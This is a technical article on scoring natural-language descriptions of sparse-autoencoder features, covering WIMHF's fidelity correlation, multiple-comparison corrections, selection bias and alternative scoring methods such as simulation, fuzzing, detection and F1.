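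The autoencoder also drops small differences, so a disagreement on a pair where the feature is inactive doesn't always mean the description is wrong. If one response mentions recycling in passing, the judge could rightly say that "emphasizes sustainability & eco-friendly options" fits it better, but a test on all pairs would count that as an error.

WIMHF's main use of the descriptions also involves only firing pairs, which are those with a nonzero activation. Movva and colleagues report that emphasizing sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. They calculated this by comparing pairs with a positive activation to pairs with a negative one. The description therefore must give the correct direction of the difference on firing pairs, which is what the test measures.

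*Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, argues that for wider claims, researchers can apply the description directly to the data and stop using the feature. Suppose a feature suggests that a certain kind of headline attracts readers, but the feature doesn't fire on every headline of that kind. Researchers can label the headlines for the concept itself and test whether it predicts engagement, which will reveal the feature's unreliability. The paper accepts that unreliable features do direct harm when people use them to detect a concept or steer a model.

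WIMHF takes this approach when it compares datasets. For selected descriptions, GPT-5-mini labelled 10,000 random pairs from each dataset, including pairs on which the original feature would have been inactive. The results are about the descriptions, so they don't depend on whether each description matches its feature.

These arguments justify leaving silent pairs out of the fidelity score, but not leaving them untested. Researchers know the activations before the judge starts, so they can choose how many pairs of each kind to include. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each description on up to 50 examples that activate the feature and 50 random silent ones. It also uses up to 50 harder silent examples, which activate another feature with a similar decoder direction. In WIMHF, the harder examples for the sustainability feature could be pairs that activate a social justice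 feature.

The rule for $r_{\text{all pairs}}$ also allows a check that needs even fewer labels. The only missing number is how often the judge gives a nonzero label to a silent pair, and labeling a sample of 100 silent pairs would estimate it to within about four percentage points. In the worked example, this would place the correlation over all pairs between about 0.61 and 0.69. Checking only the winning description for each of the 32 features would take 3,200 labels, adding about 7% to the number WIMHF already uses.

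### What a low score could mean

As Movva and colleagues point out, a high score requires an interpretable feature, a good description and a reliable judge, so a low score doesn't show which one is lacking. The feature might respond to a mixture of unrelated things, or it might have a clear meaning that GPT-5 missed or described in words that GPT-5-mini couldn't apply consistently. WIMHF drops the feature in all three cases.

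The feature's ceiling, the description's errors and the judge's errors can combine to give a mediocre score even when none of them is especially bad. For example, a feature might have a ceiling of 0.90 and a description that picks the right response on nine pairs in ten, which multiplies the score by 0.80. If the judge also reverses a tenth of its labels at random, that multiplies the score by 0.80 again, giving 0.58.

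Changing one thing at a time would help separate the causes. If trying more candidate descriptions raises the best score, the wording was part of the problem. If labelling each pair several times raises it, the judge was inconsistent. The comparison of autoencoder features with embedding dimensions and principal components changed only the features, so the autoencoder's higher average fidelity is good evidence that its features are easier to describe, which a single score could not show.

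The sample of examples also affects the score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how well several scores for individual features held up when the researchers changed one part of the procedure. One of the scores was a correlation between real activations and those a model predicted for each token from a description. The researchers calculated the share of the variance in scores that came from stable differences between features:

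$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means each feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. An ICC near 0 means a feature's scores differ as much from each other as from other features' scores. The tested features come from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

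| What changed | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description, with the same meaning | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Rewording a description changed its score little, but drawing new random examples changed the scores so much that a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on another. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as often as expected by chance. The average over all features was much steadier, staying between 0.57 and 0.71 for Pythia across four collections of text.

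WIMHF's scores should be more reliable, because it uses 300 pairs per description and the judge gives one label to a whole pair instead of predicting a value for every token. Movva and colleagues checked that retraining the autoencoder with a different random seed produced features with similar descriptions. They don't report scoring the same descriptions on a second sample of pairs, which would show how much of the difference between two features' fidelity scores is due to the sample.

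## Significance, multiple comparisons and selection

If the judge could label an unlimited number of pairs, a description unrelated to its feature would have a fidelity of zero. On 300 pairs, it will score somewhat above or below zero by chance. Movva and colleagues therefore keep a description only if its score is further from zero than chance would easily explain. Chance is more likely to produce at least one score that far from zero here than in a single test, because there are 32 features to test and each tested description is the best of five.

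### Testing one correlation against zero

Movva and colleagues use a two-sided test, which counts strong negative correlations as well as strong positive ones, but they don't name it. The standard choice starts from the straight line that best predicts the activations from the labels. Let $S_z$ and $S_\ell$ be the two sums under the square roots in the formula for fidelity, and let $n$ be the number of pairs. The slope of the line and its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) are

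$$b = r\sqrt{\frac{S_z}{S_\ell}}, \qquad \text{SE}(b) = \sqrt{\frac{(1-r^2)\,S_z}{(n-2)\,S_\ell}}$$

Dividing the slope by its standard error cancels both sums and leaves the t statistic:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

If the true correlation is zero, $t$ follows Student's t distribution, which for 300 pairs is very close to a normal distribution. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of getting a $t$ at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. For $r = 0.33$, $t$ is 6.0 and the p-value is about five in a billion.

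Rearranging the formula gives the smallest correlation that passes:

$$|r| = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + n - 2}}$$

A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a $t$ of 1.97, so with 300 pairs any correlation beyond about 0.11 is significant at that level.

The derivation assumes that the scatter around the line is normally distributed. Labels with three possible values and activations with long tails violate this assumption, but with 300 pairs that makes little difference unless a few activations are much larger than the rest. A permutation test would avoid the assumption by shuffling the labels among the pairs thousands of times and counting how often a shuffled correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. It needs no further work from the judge.

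### Thirty-two tests at once

At a threshold of 0.05, one in 20 worthless descriptions will pass on average. If the descriptions of all 32 features are worthless, we should expect $32 \times 0.05 = 1.6$ to pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP, a way of dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs, picks out the autoencoder features that matter. Two of more than 30 tests had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. The researchers instead reported the count corrected for multiple comparisons.

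WIMHF uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so if each of 32 worthless descriptions has a chance of $0.05/32$ of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 0.05. The bound holds even when the tests are related, which matters here because features from one autoencoder are not independent.

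The corrected threshold is about 0.0016, which requires a correlation of about 0.18. The table shows how the required correlation changes with the number of tests, for a fixed 300 pairs per description.

| Number of tests | Threshold for each p-value | Correlation needed | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.18 | 3.3% |
| 160 | 0.0003 | 0.21 | 4.3% |
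| 16,384 | 0.000003 | 0.27 | 7.1% |

An autoencoder with 16,384 features has 512 times as many as WIMHF's, but with 300 pairs per feature, the correlation required under Bonferroni rises only from 0.18 to 0.27. Large chance correlations quickly become very rare under the bell curve, so a slightly higher threshold offsets many more tests. Even at the higher threshold, a description that accounts for only 7% of the variance would pass, though people sometimes object that Bonferroni is too harsh for large sets of features.

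### Significance and size

Passing the test shows that a description probably has some relationship to its feature. It doesn't show that the relationship is strong. With a correlation of 0.18, a judge that always picks a side would choose the right response on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. (Whether zero is even the right level to compare with is a separate question.)

Movva and colleagues call every feature that passes the significance test "high-fidelity". This is a poor name because the correlation needed to pass depends on how many labels they collected. With 30 pairs per description, a correlation would have to reach about 0.55, but with 3,000 pairs 0.06 would be enough, and a description that accounted for a third of 1% of the variance would count as high-fidelity.

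Most of the descriptions that pass probably score well above the threshold of about 0.18. The average fidelity of 0.33 must include features that failed, since the corresponding average for principal components, 0.13, is below the threshold. On average, 12.4 of the 32 autoencoder features fail, so the 19.6 that pass must average at least 0.42 for the overall average to reach 0.33. But the paper's tables of descriptions don't list the fidelity of each one, so a reader can't tell whether "centers on time management" scored 0.2 or 0.8.

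A confidence interval would give the size of the correlation and its uncertainty together. The usual method, Fisher's transformation, converts $r$ to a scale on which its sampling error is nearly the same whatever the true value:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.33$ and 300 pairs, the transformed value is 0.343 and the standard error is 0.058. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.43. For a description that barely passes, at 0.18, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.29, so the description could be nearly useless or nearly as good as the average.

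Researchers could also test whether fidelity exceeds a useful level, rather than zero. For example, to be confident that a description's true fidelity is above 0.3, with a Bonferroni correction for 32 features, they would need to observe a fidelity of about 0.45. The term "high-fidelity" would then indicate a useful level of fidelity, and the test would need no more labels than WIMHF already collects.

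### The best of five

Movva and colleagues don't describe a separate set of pairs for the significance test, so they appear to test the same scores they used to choose the best of five candidate descriptions for each feature. If so, their correction for 32 tests doesn't account for that choice.

Suppose all the descriptions are worthless. With a single candidate, the chance of passing with a positive correlation is half of $0.05/32$, or 0.00078, because half of all lucky results are negative. Across 32 features, the chance of at least one positive pass is

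$$1 - (1 - 0.00078)^{32} \approx 2.5\%$$

With five candidates for each feature, luck has 160 opportunities. If the candidates' scores are independent, the chance becomes

$$1 - (1 - 0.00078)^{160} \approx 12\%$$

The candidates aren't independent, since the same model writes them all from examples of the same feature. If all five had the same wording and the same labels, the chance would still be 2.5%. The chance can't exceed $160 \times 0.00078$, or 12.5%, however the candidates are related.

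Selection makes a false pass up to five times as likely, but it explains very few of the passes. The expected number of false passes is at most 0.125 per dataset, or less than one across all seven datasets, compared with an average of 19.6 observed passes per dataset.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several descriptions tends to inflate its score. When a description is worthless, its correlation on 300 pairs has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{299}$, or 0.058. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of five worthless descriptions will score about 0.07 on average instead of zero.

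This is close to the largest inflation that selection can cause. If the chance errors in the five scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the inflation drops to about 0.05. If one candidate is far better than the others, it would score highest on almost any sample, so its score is hardly inflated.

Selection therefore accounts for only a small part of the average of 0.33 for autoencoder features, but it could account for up to half of the average of 0.13 for principal components. The comparison is still fair because Movva and colleagues gave both five attempts. If anything, the real difference is larger than reported, because selection raises scores most when the candidates are equally bad.

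Noise can also determine which description scores highest. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) compared 105 published descriptions of 49 features, using ten passages of text per feature. When the researchers split a set of passages in half, the highest-scoring description differed between the two halves for 25% of features in one set and 31% in another. If descriptions had been chosen at random, they would have differed for about half of the features.

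With 300 pairs, WIMHF chooses between descriptions more reliably, but it still makes mistakes. If two candidates have true fidelities of 0.33 and 0.28, and their errors are independent, it will choose the better one about three times in four. If the true values differ by 0.10, it will do so about nine times in ten. Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal descriptions does little harm, but the inflated score does more because it is the number readers see.

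### Fresh pairs or a stricter threshold

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner as before and then have the judge label 300 new pairs for it. Because the new pairs played no part in the choice, the new score is not inflated and the original threshold of $0.05/32$ is correct. This would add 9,600 labels per dataset, a fifth of what WIMHF collects now.

Collecting new labels to test the chosen descriptions is better than splitting the existing ones, since the datasets contain plenty of pairs and the judge is cheap. Splitting needs no new labels, but if WIMHF chose descriptions on 150 pairs and tested them on the other 150, the required correlation would rise from 0.18 to 0.26, and the choice of winner would be noisier. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests this kind of split on language model leaderboards, where the top model also owes its place partly to luck. Ranking models on one half of the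 tasks and scoring them on the other half gives an unbiased estimate for the selected model.

For its main result, HypotheSAEs selects descriptions and tests them in separate steps. In the released code, Movva and colleagues pick the candidate with the highest F1 for each feature. The judge then applies the chosen descriptions to holdout texts, and they test whether each description predicts the outcome, such as a restaurant's rating, on those texts. Picking the highest score may slightly inflate the reported F1, but it does not bias the final p-values because they come from the holdout texts.

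Another remedy is to correct for all 160 candidates, which raises the required correlation to 0.21. This restores the 5% limit on false passes without new labels. But it doesn't make the winner's score accurate. A description that scored 0.40 would pass easily even if its true fidelity were 0.35.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) advises researchers who report the best of several descriptions of a feature to use "inference on winners", a set of corrections that Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey published in 2024. These adjust the estimate and its interval for the fact that the best description scored highest partly by luck. They are helpful when new data is scarce, but it is not scarce here.

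### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false pass. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and is slightly better. mlr-org, a group that develops machine-learning software, describes it as uniformly more powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

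The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a different aim. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among those that pass:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{false discoveries}}{\text{all discoveries}}\right]$$

(The share counts as zero if nothing passes.) To hold this rate to a level $q$, the procedure sorts the p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

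It then accepts the $k$ smallest. The standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related.

A made-up example with eight features and 300 pairs per feature shows the difference. The last three columns give the thresholds for each row, with $q = 0.05$.

| Correlation | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | below 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
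| 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 0.19 | 0.0009 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 0.17 | 0.0031 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 0.15 | 0.0093 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 0.13 | 0.0243 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni accepts four features, Holm five and Benjamini-Hochberg six. The extra features have correlations of 0.15 and 0.13.

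Researchers often prefer Benjamini-Hochberg for exploratory work. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses it for that reason and describes it as substantially less conservative. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of features linked to a language model's mistakes, instead applies Holm's procedure to 24,576 autoencoder features. The researchers wanted strong evidence for each significant feature because a person then reads it against its description.

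That argument could also support the opposite conclusion, because a person who reads every result might notice the false ones. For WIMHF, there is a simpler reason to keep Bonferroni. If 20 of 32 features passed under Benjamini-Hochberg, the threshold would be a correlation of about 0.12. The procedure could therefore add only descriptions that explain between 1.5% and 3% of the variance. Some of those would reflect real relationships, but hardly any would be good descriptions.

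### Knockoffs

Another way to limit false discoveries is to give every feature a fake counterpart, called a knockoff, and see how often the knockoffs look important. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find which features from the small language model Pythia-70M are associated with whether a film review is positive or negative.

Let $X$ be the table of feature activations and $\tilde{X}$ the table of knockoffs. The knockoffs must meet two conditions. First, swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ unchanged, so each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original does. Second, given the real features, the knockoffs must carry no information about the outcome, here the review's sentiment.

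Enkhbayar fitted a single regression that predicts sentiment from the features and the knockoffs together. The regression has a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero. Each feature then gets a score,

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is its knockoff's. A feature that adds nothing about sentiment is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores above $t$. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The method, called knockoff+, selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest $t$ for which

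$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

The autoencoder has 32,768 features, too many for the 4,096 reviews in the study, so Enkhbayar first kept the 512 with the highest average activation, without using the sentiment labels. With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold $\tau$ was 0.158, and 129 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of the activations. Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if the activations were Gaussian, which is a rough approximation for features that are never negative and often exactly zero. The 10% limit is also an average over repetitions of the study, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false, although Enkhbayar suggests researchers could report that at most 10% are.

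The method doesn't support Enkhbayar's further conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can miss the threshold because its effect is weak, or because another feature in the regression carries the same information.

Knockoffs would be hard to use for testing descriptions. The natural adaptation is to replace sentiment with the judge's labels for one description and look for the features those labels track, ideally only one. But the 1 in the numerator means knockoff+ can't select fewer than ten features when $q$ is 0.1, or fewer than 20 when it is 0.05. Knockoff+ works best for a question like Enkhbayar's, where hundreds of features might be related to the same outcome.

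### The second correction, for people's preferences

After dropping features without a significant description, WIMHF fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, for each remaining feature. The regression predicts which response people preferred from the feature's activation and the difference in length. Because these are new tests, Movva and colleagues apply a separate Bonferroni correction. On LMArena, 22 features have a significant description, so the threshold is $0.05/22$, or 0.0023, and seven features pass it.

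It may look as if dropping ten features first makes the second test too easy, since the threshold for all 32 would have been 0.0016. It doesn't, because the first test uses only the responses, the activations and the judge's labels. It never uses people's choices. If a feature has no relationship to those choices, then learning that GPT-5 described it well doesn't make a lucky result in the second test any more likely:

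$$P\left(p_j \le \tfrac{0.05}{22} \,\Big|\, \text{feature } j \text{ has a significant description}\right) = \tfrac{0.05}{22}$$

Adding this up over 22 features gives at most 0.05, just as it would if WIMHF had only ever learned 22 features.

This argument would fail if researchers used people's choices to pick the features. Suppose that none of 32 features affected preferences, and a researcher picked the ten with the strongest apparent effects, then tested them on the same data and corrected for only ten tests. The threshold would be 0.005, but any of the 32 features could have produced a p-value that low. The probability of at least one false result would be $1 - 0.995^{32}$, or about 15% instead of 5%.

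Movva and colleagues did something similar when they chose features for their "sniff test" with three outside researchers. They took the ten features with the largest effects on preference in each of five datasets, then kept the 47 of those 50 that were significant in a joint regression. This was a reasonable way to find features worth rating, but that proportion shouldn't be used to estimate how often WIMHF's features predict preferences.

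HypotheSAEs also selects features by how well they predict the outcome, so the significance test needs separate data. Movva and colleagues learn and select the features on training texts, then test the 20 resulting descriptions on held-out texts with a threshold of $0.05/20$, or 0.0025.

WIMHF's second test can't correct a mistake in the first, because it uses the feature's activations, not the judge's labels. It shows that people's choices are related to the feature, but the claim that people dislike a response that "refuses user's request" also depends on that phrase being a good description of the feature. If a description passed the first test by luck, WIMHF could describe a real preference wrongly, and the p-value for the preference would be the same.

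Each correction also covers only the tests the researchers chose to count together. Movva and colleagues examined whether preferences in Community Alignment differ by age, country, education, gender and politics. They corrected for the number of features but apparently not for these five ways of grouping people. They list 17 significant differences, with p-values up to 0.0015, just under the threshold of $0.05/31$.

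Correcting for all 155 tests together would lower the threshold to 0.0003, and six of the 17 results would not meet it. One of the six is a difference between countries in how people respond to sustainability. Benjamini-Hochberg with $q$ at 0.05 would keep all 17 among the 155 tests, because its threshold for the seventeenth-smallest p-value would be 0.0055. The six are therefore reasonable leads, but the evidence for each one alone is weaker than it appears in the table.

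Researchers using Benjamini-Hochberg still have to decide which tests to count together. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), a study of models trained on data from individual cells, applied the procedure to three groupings of the same tests, containing 27, 95 and 153 p-values. Only 12 of its 17 main conclusions were the same under all three.

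### What a failed test does not prove

A description that fails the test might still be related to its feature. The table shows how often a single description would pass with 300 pairs and a threshold of $0.05/32$, for different values of its true fidelity.

| True fidelity | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.15 | 29% |
| 0.20 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 89% |
| 0.30 | 98% |

A failure is therefore good evidence that the description's true fidelity is below about 0.3, but not that it is zero. If the observed correlation is 0.10, the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.21, which includes both zero and values at which the description would usually pass on a new sample.

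A nonsignificant correlation does not show that a feature has no short description, because GPT-5 may have missed a clear meaning or the judge may have applied a good description badly. To conclude that no short description exists, researchers would have to try many more candidates, preferably from more than one model, and find that the confidence intervals for all of them stayed below a threshold set in advance.

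Movva and colleagues report that most features get a significant description, particularly in larger datasets. This is probably because the autoencoder learns clearer features from more pairs. The test doesn't become more sensitive with more data, since WIMHF uses 300 pairs per description whatever the size of the dataset. If so, a description may fail on a small dataset because the autoencoder had too little training data, and the same difference between responses might get a good description in a larger dataset.

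The failures can also cause WIMHF to miss preferences. On LMArena, ten of the 32 features never reach the second test, so the list of preferences would not include them, even if people's votes depend strongly on some of them.

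## Other ways to score a description

WIMHF scores a description by correlating a feature's signed activations with labels for which of two responses the description fits better. Most other projects describe features of single texts, so their judges instead predict an activation for every token, a yes or no for a whole text, or a rough level of strength. What the judge predicts, and on which texts, determines which bad descriptions get a low score, and descriptions that are too broad are the hardest to catch.

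### Predicting the activation on every token

OpenAI's 2023 project scored descriptions by simulation. GPT-4 was given a description and predicted how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. The score was the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. To score well, a description has to identify the right words as well as the right kind of text.

OpenAI calculated this score on two samples. The random-only sample represents ordinary text, but most neurons activate so rarely that the sample contains few activations to predict. The top-and-random sample adds the texts that activate the neuron most strongly. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI also added these texts to find out whether the method would work if each neuron had only one meaning, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short description could cover everything they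 do.

Even the top-and-random scores were mostly low. Neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 averaged 0.147, and scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models. OpenAI also looked for directions (weighted mixtures of neurons) that were easier to describe. It started from random directions, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to fit GPT-4's predictions better, and repeated. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. Because OpenAI had optimized them for this score, the result shows that describable directions exist, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 makes any special use of them.

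OpenAI also tested the predictions by putting them back into GPT-2 in place of the neuron's real activations. If $m$ is GPT-2's normal output, $m_{\text{sim}}$ its output with the predicted activations and $m_{\text{mean}}$ its output with the neuron fixed at its average, the ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{E[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{sim}}, m)]}{E[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{mean}}, m)]}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. A score of 1 means that the predicted activations work as well as the real ones in GPT-2, and 0 means they work no better than the average activation. This test took a lot of computation, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

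Even the correlation is expensive to compute for large numbers of features. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, would cost $18,700 if the judge predicted one token at a time. A faster version that gets all the predictions in one pass would cost $3,600, but it requires the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, which the companies that sell access to the strongest models don't provide.

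### Why broad descriptions score well

The research group EleutherAI, which published an early version of Paulo and colleagues' methods in July 2024, argued that simulation gives overly broad descriptions high scores. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a judge that predicts an activation on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

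The sample causes this. In the texts with the strongest activations, nearly every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", and a few random texts may not contain the word at all, so the broad description and the correct one lead to almost the same predictions. Over a whole corpus, their predictions would differ more. Suppose the feature has the same activation every time it fires, and only a fifth of all uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't". For a rare word, the correlation for the broad description would be close to $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45.

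In its list of contributions, OpenAI credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found high error rates in even the most confident explanations.

### Sorting texts by yes or no

EleutherAI proposed treating a description as a classifier that separates texts on which a feature fires from texts on which it doesn't. In detection, the judge reads five texts at a time and decides whether the description fits each whole text. In fuzzing, it decides whether the description fits the marked words in a text. For the wrong examples in fuzzing, EleutherAI marked random other words in texts on which the feature fires.

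Both tests need only one answer per text, so they take far less compute than simulation. Paulo and colleagues compared them with simulation and two other scores on 800 descriptions. They also had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to describing the activation of the tokens. The table gives Spearman correlations.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with simulation | Cost per 100,000 features |
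|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.60 | – | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 | $676 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.44 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.15 | not reported |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.28 | about $50 |

Surprisal scoring measures how much a description helps a language model predict the words of a text, compared with an uninformative description. A good description should help more on texts that activate the feature than on texts that don't. The embedding score doesn't use a judge, because it only compares embeddings.

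Fuzzing did best in this comparison, at a small fraction of simulation's cost. But the rating scale seems to be meant for texts on which the feature fires. If people saw only those texts, they could not notice when a description also fit texts on which the feature did not fire. In that case, agreement with their ratings is no evidence that a score detects overly broad descriptions.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score because each can fail where another succeeds. One description was about verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge could match a marked "is" to the description, but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any text contains such a verb. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could recognize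 a marked web address but couldn't predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

The new tests only partly fix the problem that motivated them. EleutherAI acknowledged that the tests still favor broad descriptions when the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, since a random text is unlikely to contain "stop" in any context. It also found that its judge "utterly fails" to reject wrongly marked texts in fuzzing, even though the marks were on random words.

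Another approach is to have a model write new texts from the description and count how many fire the feature. This can reveal that a description is too broad, because a text with "stop" in the wrong context won't fire the feature. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 descriptions, and many descriptions produced texts that didn't fire the feature. This test can miss that a description is too narrow. If a description mentions only "don't stop", every text written from it may fire the feature, and the test won't show that "won't stop" fires it too.

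### F1 and the triangle inequality

HypotheSAEs also uses yes-or-no labels. Its judge reads 100 positive and 100 negative examples of a feature and decides whether the description applies to each. F1 combines recall, the share of positive examples that get a yes, with precision, the share of yes answers that are for positive examples:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

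Suppose the judge marks 80 of 100 positive examples and 9 of 100 negative ones as matching the description. Recall is 0.80, precision is 80/89, or 0.90, and F1 is 0.85. A description that applies to every text would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.6 is poor even though a correlation of 0.6 would be good.

Movva and colleagues also worked out what recall and precision imply for the purpose of HypotheSAEs, which is to find descriptions that predict an outcome. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature fires on a text and 0 when it doesn't, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the described concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and let $Y$ be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a reader clicks on a headline. They measure the predictive power of a feature by the difference in the average outcome between texts that fire it and texts that don't:

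$$S(Z) = \big|E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\big|$$

$S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the description. Their result, which they call a triangle inequality, is that the two can't differ by more than

$$\big|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\big| \le \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min\big(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\big)}$$

The numerator comes from comparing texts that fire the feature with texts that contain the concept. If recall is 0.8, a fifth of the texts that fire the feature lack the concept, and in the worst case their outcomes differ as much as possible from the rest. The denominator comes from how $S$ is defined. The average outcome over all texts includes the texts that fire the feature, so the difference in average outcome between texts that fire it and texts that don't equals the difference between texts that fire it and all texts, divided by $\Pr[Z=0]$.

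For example, take a feature that fires on 9% of texts and a description with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9. The feature and the concept occur together in $0.09 \times 0.8 = 7.2\%$ of texts, so the concept is present in $0.072/0.9 = 8\%$. The feature is silent on 91% of texts and the concept is absent from 92%, which gives a bound of

$$\frac{1 - 0.8}{\min(0.92,\ 0.91)} = \frac{0.2}{0.91} \approx 0.22$$

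If the click rate is 30 percentage points higher for headlines that activate the feature, it must be at least 8 points higher for headlines that match the description. If the difference for the feature is only 15 points, the inequality doesn't guarantee any increase for the description.

The loss can be close to the bound. Suppose readers click only on the fifth of firing headlines that the description misses. The click rate is then 20 points higher when the feature fires, but 2 points lower when the description applies. A loss this large requires the description's mistakes to be related to the outcome. If the mistakes are unrelated to clicks, the description in this example keeps 88% of the feature's predictive power.

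The inequality requires the precision over the whole dataset, but HypotheSAEs tests descriptions on a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which overstates the precision. Suppose the 9 mistaken yes answers came from 100 typical texts on which the feature is silent. Among 1,000 texts from the dataset, the judge would say yes to 72 of the 90 on which the feature fires and to about 82 of the 910 on which it doesn't. Precision would be 0.47 instead of 0.90, and the bound would rise from 0.22 to 0.63. HypotheSAEs doesn't depend on the bound, because it later tests whether each description predicts the outcome on held-out texts.

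The inequality doesn't cover WIMHF's signed activations, though Movva and colleagues suspect that similar results hold for other measures of predictive power. For correlations, a standard result plays the same role. If a description has fidelity $f$ and its feature has a positive correlation $r$ with an outcome, the correlation between the description's labels and the outcome is at least

$$fr - \sqrt{(1-f^2)(1-r^2)}$$

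This is above zero only when $f^2 + r^2 > 1$. At WIMHF's average fidelity of 0.33, $r$ would have to be above 0.94, and no single feature predicts people's choices nearly that well. So we can't tell from WIMHF's scores alone that a description points in the same direction as its feature's effect on preferences. We have to assume that the description's mistakes are unrelated to people's choices, which would make the correlation $fr$.

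### Predicting a level of strength

Yes-or-no labels don't capture how strongly a feature fires. Dugan and colleagues, who used autoencoder features to detect AI-written text, had a judge predict this strength. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the judge, read a description and snippets from 50 documents, and assigned each document to a quantile bin, with a separate bin for documents where the feature didn't fire. The score is the Spearman correlation between predicted and true bins.

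They kept only features that scored above 0.7. In a published set of autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, 33,624 of about 65,500 features passed this threshold, and 9,355 passed a threshold of 0.85.

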